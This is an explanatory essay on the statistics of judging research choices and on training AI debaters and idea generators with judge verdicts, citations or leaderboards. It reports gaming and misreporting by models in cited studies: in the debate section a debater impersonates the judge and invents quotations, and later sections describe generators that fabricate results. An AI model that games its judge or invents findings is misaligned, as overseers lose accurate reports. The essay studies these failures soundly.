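n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent power. Distinguishing an adviser with 60 per cent accuracy from chance takes 194 choices, and with 55 per cent accuracy it takes 783, so halving the adviser's edge over chance roughly quadruples the number.

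Comparing two success rates takes more decisions, because both rates are uncertain. In an earlier example, directions picked by skilled heads of research succeeded 15 per cent of the time and everyone else's succeeded 10 per cent of the time. To tell the two groups apart, we would need

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 686

decisions in each group, where 0.125 is the average of the two rates. Comparing the value of the results instead of counting successes would probably take even longer, because returns are heavy-tailed.

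The table converts these numbers into years for an organisation that learns the outcomes of ten strategic decisions a year.

| Difference to detect | Resolved decisions | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 70% accuracy from chance | 47 | 5 |
| 60% accuracy from chance | 194 | 19 |
| 55% accuracy from chance | 783 | 78 |
| 15% success rate from 10% | 1,372 (686 in each group) | 137 |

Ten resolved decisions a year is a generous estimate for agendas that need thirty people each. We also can't start counting until the first outcomes come in, so if outcomes take 15 years, confirming an accuracy of 60 per cent takes 34 years in total. We could identify an outstanding adviser much sooner, but only if we could see which option was the better choice, and outcomes often favour the worse one, as with the long shot A and the safer B.

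People who test AI models can enlarge a small sample by writing more questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that detecting a difference of three percentage points between two models takes about 969 questions under reasonable assumptions. A laboratory can't produce hundreds of additional research agendas to test its judgment.

The same shortage makes it hard to acquire research taste, the judgement researchers rely on when no procedure gives them the answer, such as when choosing a problem. A researcher often learns within hours or days whether she designed an experiment well. It takes months or longer to learn whether the project was a good idea, so she may see only 20 or 30 such outcomes in a decade. She can learn more from each one by writing down her predictions and working out why they were wrong. A mentor can comment on her choices straight away, but then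 she is learning the mentor's opinion, which may itself rest on a few dozen projects.

### Decisions that share a cause

These calculations assume that each decision is independent of the others. If decisions come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster have a correlation of r, then n decisions are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For example, 200 decisions in clusters of 20 with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 200 ÷ 6.7, or about 30. If all 200 belong to one cluster, they are worth about three, and adding more decisions to the cluster hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r.

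If the correlation is close to 1, for example because every direction depends on cheaper computing, the whole record provides little more information than a single observation, however many decisions it contains.

The loss can be large. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the margin of error, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

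Shared causes can even make the best forecaster lose. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) imagine a set of events that all have the same probability, equally likely to be 25 or 75 per cent. Nobody knows which beforehand, so the best forecast for every event is 50 per cent. But as the number of events grows, a forecaster who says 50 per cent becomes more certain to lose, either to someone who always says 25 or to someone who always says 75.

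### The best of many debaters

A laboratory that trains debaters will probably compare many versions and keep the one with the best record. Suppose it tests 100 debaters on 20 choices each, and all of them are guessing. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one gets 15 or more right, and the best score averages about 15.5, or 77 per cent. If one of the hundred were instead the adviser with 60 per cent accuracy, she would have the highest score outright only about 4 per cent of the time.

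Even with 194 choices, the luckiest of 100 guessers would score about 59 per cent on average, almost the same as the skilled adviser's expected score. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent limit on false alarms by the number of debaters, which raises the number of choices required from 194 to 464. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies a correction of this kind to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

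This happens on public leaderboards of AI models too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 software tasks attempted by 173 models. The two leaders tied at 79.2 per cent, and Xu and colleagues couldn't distinguish the top 13 models from one another. They estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the leaders' score. This inflation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so with 20 tasks instead of 500 it would be about five times as large.

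Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on another leaderboard. In 391 of them, the difference was too small to support the ranking, even before accounting for companies that test several versions privately and submit the best. They also found that because similar models make similar mistakes, 27 versions of one model create only as many chances for a lucky win as 5 to 19 independent models would. A hundred debaters trained from the same model would therefore produce fewer lucky winners than a hundred independent coin-tossers.

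Keeping only the top performer also rewards gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster that has no idea which party will win an election. It can pick one and make all its other political forecasts fit that result. Half the time it will do extremely well, so it is much more likely to rank first than a forecaster that admits its uncertainty. A debater could do the same by making every argument depend on one technological trend.

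People respond to this incentive as well. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) explains that in a winner-takes-all tournament, those just behind the leader have a reason to make more extreme forecasts near the end. When he was leading a football forecasting tournament in his mathematics department, he switched to forecasts more cautious than his beliefs to protect his lead.

### Attempts to keep score

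Few people have tried to measure judgement over the decades that matter for research agendas. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it ran into some of the same problems.

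In March 2023 he added a note about new results from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected forecasts from specialists and other well-informed people in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored these forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The 13 forecasters in the first round and 34 in the second answered 42 questions about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and 40 about changes to borders.

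Nuclear specialists did better than the others on the nuclear questions. Their average Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (lower is better), was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on the border questions, where they scored 0.097 and the others scored 0.092. So long-range forecasting skill may exist in some subjects and not in others.

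The nuclear result rests on less evidence than it seems. The main comparison used 126 scores because it counted each question once for each of the three periods. The country acquired weapons in only ten of the 126 cases, all of them from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's, so these ten cases contain perhaps two independent events. The many countries that didn't acquire weapons also provide some evidence, since the specialists raised fewer false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

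They also show how much a single event can matter. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent, and the others put it at 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one.

Open Philanthropy has a much larger record, though most of it covers short periods. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that its staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants. They had scored 743 as true or false, usually scoring their own, and another 487 were overdue for scoring. The scored predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 per cent. Only 13 per cent of the 2,850 were about outcomes four or more years away.

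The 743 predictions weren't independent, since each grant had between three and eight of them. If we assume five per grant and a correlation of 0.3 between predictions about the same grant, they are equivalent to about 340 independent predictions. That is still a respectable number, but many of the predictions were about things like whether a grantee would hire staff on time, which an organisation can forecast well and still fund the wrong field.

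Two smaller records show how slowly outcomes accumulate. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports results for 198 of the 660 forecasts the charity evaluator made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell couldn't score some of the others on time because it hadn't yet done the analysis they referred to. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 69 graded predictions from eight annual reports, with 57 per cent correct when partial successes count as half. If each prediction had been a choice between two equally likely answers, 69 of them would give only a 38 per cent chance of distinguishing 60 per cent accuracy from guessing. The predictions didn't have that form, so it is hard to say what score guessing would have produced.

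### Getting more from each decision

A laboratory can reduce the number of decisions it needs, but every method adds an assumption. The easiest is to record probabilities instead of yes-or-no calls. Suppose the adviser's 60 per cent accuracy comes from being right 70 per cent of the time on half her choices and guessing on the rest. If she says beforehand which choices are guesses, the laboratory can ignore those and needs only 94 choices in total instead of 194.

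This assumes she knows when she is guessing and admits it. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, helps because it gives her the best expected score when she reports what she believes. But as MacKay points out, the incentive disappears if her reward depends on passing a threshold instead of rising in proportion to her score.

Two good forecasters are also hard to tell apart when they give probabilities. If an event has a 50 per cent chance, and one forecaster says 50 per cent while the other says 60, the second will score 0.09 better if the event happens and 0.11 worse if it doesn't. The average difference is only 0.01, and detecting it takes about 785 questions.

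Another method is to test two advisers on the same decisions, which removes the luck of who got the easier ones. Telling an adviser with 60 per cent accuracy from one with 50 per cent takes 388 decisions each if they face different decisions, but only about 234 if they face the same ones and disagree on 30 per cent of them. Miller recommends this kind of pairing for AI models, where it requires nothing extra. It has a serious flaw for research directions, because only the decisions on which the advisers disagree help to separate them, and in those the laboratory usually sees the outcome of just one adviser's choice.

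Laboratories could also pool their records. If twenty laboratories each resolved ten decisions a year, they would have 200, enough to detect an accuracy of 60 per cent within about a year. This assumes that they grade decisions the same way, that their advisers are about equally good, and that their results are independent. But laboratories follow the same trends, and if the correlation among one year's decisions were only 0.1, the 200 would provide as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about ten, independent decisions.

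The remaining option is to ask questions that resolve sooner. If each of ten decisions a year came with five milestones, and results for milestones of the same decision had a correlation of 0.3, the laboratory would gain the equivalent of about 23 independent results a year. It would then reach 194 results in eight to nine years instead of 19.

Forecasting tournaments already identify skilled people this way. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise that organisers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2 per cent. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) note growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, so the winners aren't just lucky. A faster method may be possible, since *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour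 test that explains 75 per cent of the variation in forecasters' accuracy.

All of this assumes that people who are good at short-range questions are also good at choosing research agendas. They may well be better than average, but nobody can confirm it without the long-range outcomes that the short questions were supposed to replace. Tetlock's border specialists show that even knowledge of a subject doesn't always help.

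A laboratory could also settle for weaker evidence, since the 5 and 80 per cent figures are only conventions. After 20 choices each, an adviser with 60 per cent accuracy will have a better record than a coin-tosser about 68 per cent of the time and a worse one about 21 per cent of the time. If the laboratory must pick one of the two, it should pick the one with the better record. It should be much more careful when choosing the best of a hundred advisers, or when the winner will go on to advise on every agenda it funds.

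## What do debaters learn from immediate verdicts?

It takes about 194 outcomes to distinguish an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who tosses a coin. A laboratory that learns the outcomes of ten research-direction decisions a year would need about 19 years to collect that many. The same laboratory could hold 194 AI debates in a morning and get a verdict from each. It could also get a verdict on any question that two debaters can argue about, including whether to fund an agenda that nobody will ever pursue.

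Kenton and colleagues make the practical case for verdicts in a blog post about their debate experiments. Most work has parts that no program can check, and open-ended research consists almost entirely of such parts. Human judges are too slow when a single attempt can run to millions of tokens. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect each generation of AI systems to provide the rewards for training the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

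The reward may measure what persuades this particular judge today. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose Alice chooses which of two directions to defend, and the judge favours the better one 60 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are random, defending the better direction earns an average reward of 0.6 and defending the worse one earns 0.4, so over thousands of debates Alice learns to defend the better one. Now suppose the judge always favours the safer direction, which is the better one 60 per cent of the time. The judge is as accurate as before, but Alice learns never to defend the riskier one, and further training strengthens this habit.

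### Fooling the judge

The best evidence on what debaters learn from verdicts comes from the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it. The debaters' model was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The debaters' model solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

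Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In the first, she had no opponent and the judge read her solution. In the second, a program checked her final answer against the reference answer, which shows roughly how well training could work with a perfect judge.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution alone | 72.6% |
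| Judge also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Program checks the reference answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 per cent, of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. The gain is only two percentage points, and the 45 per cent figure is quite uncertain because it depends on a single run trained with reference answers. If that run's true peak were at the low end of its 95 per cent interval, the recovered share would be about 65 per cent.

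More importantly, without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. She had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or Bob, and she declared some problems flawed. By 30 per cent of the way through training, she was impersonating one of them in about 90 per cent of cases. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice took longer to reach her peak accuracy but then stayed close to it.

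Bob didn't become an honest critic, though. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. He used bold type and capitals and insisted that her solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

In early runs with no limit on the length of Bob's criticism, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, while Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then capped his visible text at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised him for going over. They think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which Alice's accuracy improved but Bob learned to win with spurious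 criticisms.

Bob's conduct matters less in mathematics because Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who should make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. But a laboratory head choosing an agenda would probably want to read the objections too. And 150 words may be enough to identify a wrong step in a calculation, but they leave little room to explain why a five-year programme will fail.

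### Closer to a research decision

Some of Kenton and colleagues' smaller experiments resemble research-direction decisions more closely. In one, they switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Someone judging a research agenda is in much the same position. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy improved a good deal, nearly matching what she had achieved with the stronger judge and no reply.

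In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, as a judge of two research agendas must. Alice learned to fool the judge faster in this format than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. This test was preliminary and had no critic, which might have prevented Alice from fooling the judge.

Reward hacking also developed faster when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. They think this is because a trick that fools the judge on one question will probably work on others, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. If they are right, a laboratory with only a few dozen real agendas to debate should expect its debaters to learn the tricks first.

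Instructions mattered much less than rewards. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as usual. They think solving the problem was still the easiest way to win. That is encouraging for mathematics, but nobody knows whether a sound assessment is also the easiest way to win an argument about research agendas.

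In another experiment, Bob was rewarded for leading the judge to the truth, as determined by the reference answers. He could learn to recognise whether Alice's solutions were correct, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge. So a debater may know the right answer and still fail to persuade the judge of it.

Kenton and colleagues could detect the reward hacking only because they had the answers. Going by reward alone, the Alice without an opponent seemed to improve throughout. Anyone training debaters on research agendas would see a similar rise in reward and couldn't tell whether the advice was getting better or the judge was getting easier to fool. For tasks without answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking the results with a more powerful AI judge that isn't used in training. This would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge. But the stronger judge might share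 some of the weaker one's biases, and it has no information about how the research will turn out either.

### Using experts as the answer key

Expert opinion is the obvious substitute for a reference answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer. Their work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic and covers proposals for AI safety research. They built the test as follows:

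1. A model, Claude Opus 4.6, read 93 proposals that people had written for the fellowship and worked out questions that might have motivated them. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own.
2. The model wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of these questions.
3. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four researchers scored each proposal.
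4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for scoring and four for discussion. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time overall, and 59 per cent of the time when the researcher was strongly confident. After the discussions, agreement was 49 per cent overall and 68 per cent when the researcher was strongly confident. Neither discussion nor confidence alone produced the improvement to 68 per cent.

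Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements made after the discussions, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that experts agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent.

With so few pairs, a test would have only about a 50 per cent chance of distinguishing 60 per cent accuracy from guessing. The score may also be out of date, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version of the model in November. The 77 per cent figure covers only pairs in which a confident expert saw a clear difference. A laboratory's choice between two serious agendas is probably more like the pairs that Baig and colleagues left out.

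The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the scoring guide told them not to. Fable 5 got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the overall score was measured the same way, it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Debaters trained against such a judge would learn to stress how neatly their agenda answers the question, whether or not the agenda is good.

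Recordings of the discussions give some idea of what a debate could fix. In about a third of the disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, the text confused both researchers, or one of them didn't know about earlier work. An opponent could correct most of these mistakes. In another 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how widely a technique would work, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A good argument might narrow both kinds of difference, but researchers usually need experimental results to settle the first, and they need a decision about the laboratory's priorities to settle the second.

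The labels in TASTE are also experts' preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. In *TasteVal*, where experiments produce a score within days, the best model needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result. A test graded by experts couldn't have revealed an advantage like this, although the tasks are too different for the result to show that models are also better at choosing research agendas.

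Two other recent tests of research taste have the same limitation. Hall and Myers found that the newest models mostly failed to pick better questions than a leading political scientist had, but the comparison relied on graders' opinions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' proposals poorly matched what researchers published the following year, but those publications only show what researchers chose to do, not whether they chose well.

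### Ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared immediate verdicts on research ideas with verdicts on the papers that resulted. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, some written by experts and some by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas. The team then assigned 43 of them at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

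| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored more than a point higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness, but lower on effectiveness after execution. The second difference could easily be chance, since there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is much stronger, because comparing each idea with itself removes much of the variation between ideas.

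Reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed that the method would work, and had also given credit for plans that turned out to be impractical. One AI idea had excited reviewers because the plan included having native speakers of several languages rate the results. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, although excluding those six ideas didn't change the main result. A debater could win rewards with similar promises, since the verdict comes before anyone has to keep them. But the original reviewers heard no opponent, and a competent Bob might have questioned whether there was money to pay native speakers.

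Scores given before the work were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between effectiveness scores from before and after the work was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With so few ideas, either figure is still consistent with a true correlation of nearly 0.5.

Even a perfect judge of decision quality might do no better. Suppose half of a set of projects are like the earlier long shot A (a 10 per cent chance of 100 units), half are like the safer B (a 60 per cent chance of 10), and the judge knows their expected values. The correlation between these values and the results would be only about 0.09, because luck accounts for nearly all the variation in results. Si and colleagues' ten-point scores vary much less, so luck is probably a smaller part of the explanation there.

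But luck can't easily explain why the AI ideas fell so much further on average, because random assignment should have given both groups similar luck and similarly able researchers. The first reviewers therefore seem to have consistently overrated something about the AI ideas, and training would exploit this kind of mistake.

The study is a limited guide to current debates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a three-month prompting project is far smaller than a research agenda. The "outcome" is also a score from a second group of reviewers. They had much more information than the first group, but they were still judging whether a paper was exciting or effective, and nobody measured what the work led to.

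### When one wrong verdict is expensive

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets out the assumptions needed for verdicts to be a reliable training signal. They aim to show that an AI system won't sabotage research inside a company, and don't claim to guarantee good strategy. But one copy of their hypothetical system would help staff prioritise research directions, so it is fair to ask whether the assumptions would hold for that task.

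The first assumption is that judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, as in the example of the judge who is right 60 per cent of the time, so they worry only about systematic ones. In mathematics, researchers can look for these by comparing verdicts with known answers. Elsewhere, they can check whether verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. Research directions are a hard case because reviewers tend to penalise risky work and TASTE's experts barely agreed before they talked. The safety case also excludes value judgements, which would rule out many disagreements about how important a direction is.

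Some truths may be knowable only from experience with many examples, in which case a debater can't defend them step by step. This problem applies strongly to research taste. A head of research may have a justified hunch, based on thirty earlier projects, that an agenda won't work, but debate would put her at a disadvantage against someone with a tidy argument.

The second assumption is that the stakes of each decision are low. Write ρ for the most that one decision can lose, k for the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T for the total number of decisions. If the verdicts are always right, continued training can keep the total loss roughly in proportion to

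ρ × k × √T

Suppose that 10,000 units are at stake in total, that the system retrains after every decision (k = 1), and that the limit on the loss is exactly this product. If the total is spread evenly over 10,000 small decisions, each can lose 1 unit, and the limit is 1 × √10,000 = 100 units, or 1 per cent of the total. If it is spread evenly over ten strategic decisions, each can lose 1,000 units, and the limit is 1,000 × √10 ≈ 3,162 units, or 32 per cent.

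Occasional wrong verdicts cause a similar problem. With an error rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 small decisions will include about 100 mistakes, which together lose at most 1 per cent of the total value. Ten strategic decisions have a nearly 10 per cent chance of including at least one mistake, and a single mistake can lose a tenth of the total value. The laboratory also could not confirm a 1 per cent error rate from only ten decisions.

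The third assumption is that training continues while people use the system, with a debate on every answer. This could work quickly even for research directions, because the system retrains on verdicts without waiting for outcomes. But another verdict from the same judge can correct only mistakes the judge can recognise. If the judge always favours safe directions, retraining every evening will keep producing a system that recommends them.

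The safety case needs two more things that are hard to guarantee. The debaters mustn't hold back strong arguments to keep training from reinforcing them. They also mustn't be able to win with an argument whose flaw is too well hidden for either side to find. For example, a plan for a research agenda might have fifty plausible steps, one of them impossible, and Bob may have no practical way to find out which.

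Buhl and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They don't think anyone can make a strong version of the argument with current techniques, and they state that both the low-stakes claim and the protection from continued training fail when a few errors can do great harm. A laboratory could stay closer to their assumptions by using debate for many small choices, such as which pilot study to run next. It would then need another reason to trust the debaters' advice on whether to move thirty people to a new agenda.

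### A biased verdict or a noisy outcome?

Outcomes would not necessarily be a better reward. A judge gives a verdict before anyone knows the result, so outcome bias can't affect it and money that the winning direction receives later can't inflate it. A judge can also consider how large a success could be, whereas the single outcome of a long shot is usually a failure.

The earlier example shows how large this advantage can be. Direction A is better than B by 4 units on average. Suppose that someone could see both outcomes each time. The difference between them would still vary around 4 with a standard deviation of

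√(100² × 0.1 × 0.9 + 10² × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 30

units. Now suppose that a judge underrates A and puts the difference at 1 unit, an error of 3. Averaging outcomes would produce a typical error that small only after about 103 comparisons. At ten resolved decisions a year, that would take a decade, even if every decision were between the same two kinds of direction. The judge's verdict is available today, and it favours A.

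But if the judge underrates A by 5 units, the estimated difference becomes −1, and the judge picks B every time. More debates wouldn't correct this, whereas averaging many outcomes would eventually show that A is better. The argument for verdicts is therefore strongest when the judge's bias is smaller than the real difference between the options. The bias is most likely to exceed that difference in close decisions, though a wrong choice also does less harm when the options are nearly equal.

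Training can make the bias worse, because debaters search for whatever persuades the judge. In the mathematics experiment, the judge's verdicts on Alice became less accurate as she learned to exploit them, although the judge never changed. A laboratory that measured its judge's bias before training would therefore have to measure it again on arguments from the trained debaters. Kenton and colleagues could measure bias with an answer key. For research agendas, the laboratory would need cases where it already had good reason to know which direction was better.

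## What do models learn from later research outcomes?

Old research choices are one source of such cases. A laboratory can show a model two ideas from 2015, hide their outcomes and ask which did better. It can score the answer immediately because the result is already known. The reward then depends on what happened rather than on what a judge found convincing.

The laboratory still has to decide what "did better" means. The outcomes recorded in large numbers are mostly citations and benchmark scores, so researchers have trained models on those.

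### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first trained a model to judge papers and then used it to train a second model that proposes research. They did this as follows:

1. They took 2.1 million papers that had appeared on the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024.
2. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30 per cent of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.
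3. A language model, the judge, read both titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about them and picked a paper. It earned 1 for picking the more-cited paper and 0 otherwise.
4. A second model, the generator, read a recent, highly cited paper and wrote eight ideas for follow-up work, each in the form of a title and abstract.
5. The judge compared every idea with every other one, which took 28 comparisons. Each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

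Without the matching in step 2, the judge could do well just by picking the older paper or the one from the bigger field.

On 1,000 new pairs, the most accurate judge, which has 30 billion parameters, picked the more-cited paper 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.7 per cent before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, was right 81.6 per cent of the time, a difference of 11 pairs that could easily be luck. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period the training covered, the judge was right 83.1 per cent of the time. These are good scores, because an answer counted only if the model gave it with the papers in both orders. But the test pairs were easier than the training pairs, since the citation gap had to be at least half of the higher count.

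Models do much worse when the papers are more alike. In a small informal test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models with reinforcement learning, each with at least 20 citations. From short summaries, none of the three could predict which papers had gained citations fastest over 15 months. When Gemini read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one, but those sections often discuss the results. Nobody gave people the same task, so the test doesn't show that the models were worse than experts.

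### What the generator's reward came from

Tong and colleagues reward their generator using the judge's verdicts, never research outcomes directly. The judge used here is a smaller version that is right about real papers 77.3 per cent of the time. By majority vote, three other language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time.

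Most of that gain didn't require citations. When Tong and colleagues trained the same generator with an ordinary, untrained model as the judge, the generator won 73.0 per cent of the time. If 50 per cent means no improvement, training with this judge accounted for 23 of the 31.5 points, nearly three-quarters. For follow-ups to papers from later in 2025, it accounted for 20.5 of 33 points. Citation training made the judge a better source of reward, but much of the generator's apparent progress came from learning to produce output that a language model rates highly.

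Together, the three graders pick the more-cited of two real papers 84.4 per cent of the time, but the abstracts of those papers report what somebody found. In one published example, by contrast, the generator proposed a new training method and wrote an abstract claiming that it worked, although nobody had run it. One grader liked the idea partly because it was "better-branded", and another because other researchers could adopt it easily. Those are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they aren't evidence of whether the method works. The untrained generator also made up results in its abstract, so training didn't create this behaviour, but nothing in the reward discouraged it.

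Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the generated ideas, that citations can miss work that becomes influential late, and that the judge's input includes little beyond titles and abstracts.

### Citation levels and leaderboards

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that comparing two arbitrary papers may teach a model which topics are popular. They had a language model extract the goal and main idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024. They sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. They trained one model to predict a paper's level from its goal and idea, and used its predictions as the reward for training an idea generator.

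*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses leaderboards instead of citations. Leaderboards are public tables that rank methods by their scores on a shared test. The model is given a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and predicts which method scored higher. The dataset has 11,488 such pairs, all about language processing. This label is the closest of the three to merit, because being fashionable doesn't in itself raise a method's score, though a method can score higher if more people work on tuning it.

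| Study | What the model predicts | Trained model | Best untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Which of two papers has more citations | 82.7% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Kale and colleagues | Which of five citation levels a paper reached | 48.0% | 27.7% (GPT-5) |
| Mule and colleagues | Which of two methods scored higher | 77.1% | 61.1% (GPT-5) |

A model that guessed at random would score about 20 per cent on the five levels. On the two comparisons, it would score 50 per cent if it kept the same guess when the order changed, and 25 per cent if it guessed again.

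Kale and colleagues' generator has the same weakness as the one that Tong and colleagues trained. Three OpenAI models compared each of its ideas with the idea in a real paper that had the same goal. By majority vote, they rated 52 per cent of its ideas as impactful, up from 31 per cent before training. All three rated the trained generator higher than the untrained one, but GPT-4.1 rated 82 per cent of its ideas as impactful and GPT-5.1 only 20 per cent, so the 52 per cent figure means very little. In one published example, the trained generator claimed record performance on two benchmarks for a system that doesn't exist, which the untrained version didn't do. One example proves little, but a judge that can't check results can reward a generator for inventing them. Kale and colleagues warn that the graders may have stylistic biases, that extraction can lose detail, and that citations partly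 reflect visibility and the customs of a field.

The leaderboard model's skill also transferred poorly. Its score fell from 77.1 per cent to 45.7 per cent, about the same as GPT-5's, on 705 pairs from outside language processing with results from 2024 or later. Nearly all of the trained versions favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs. Newer methods usually do score higher, but favouring them doesn't help a laboratory choose between two new ideas.

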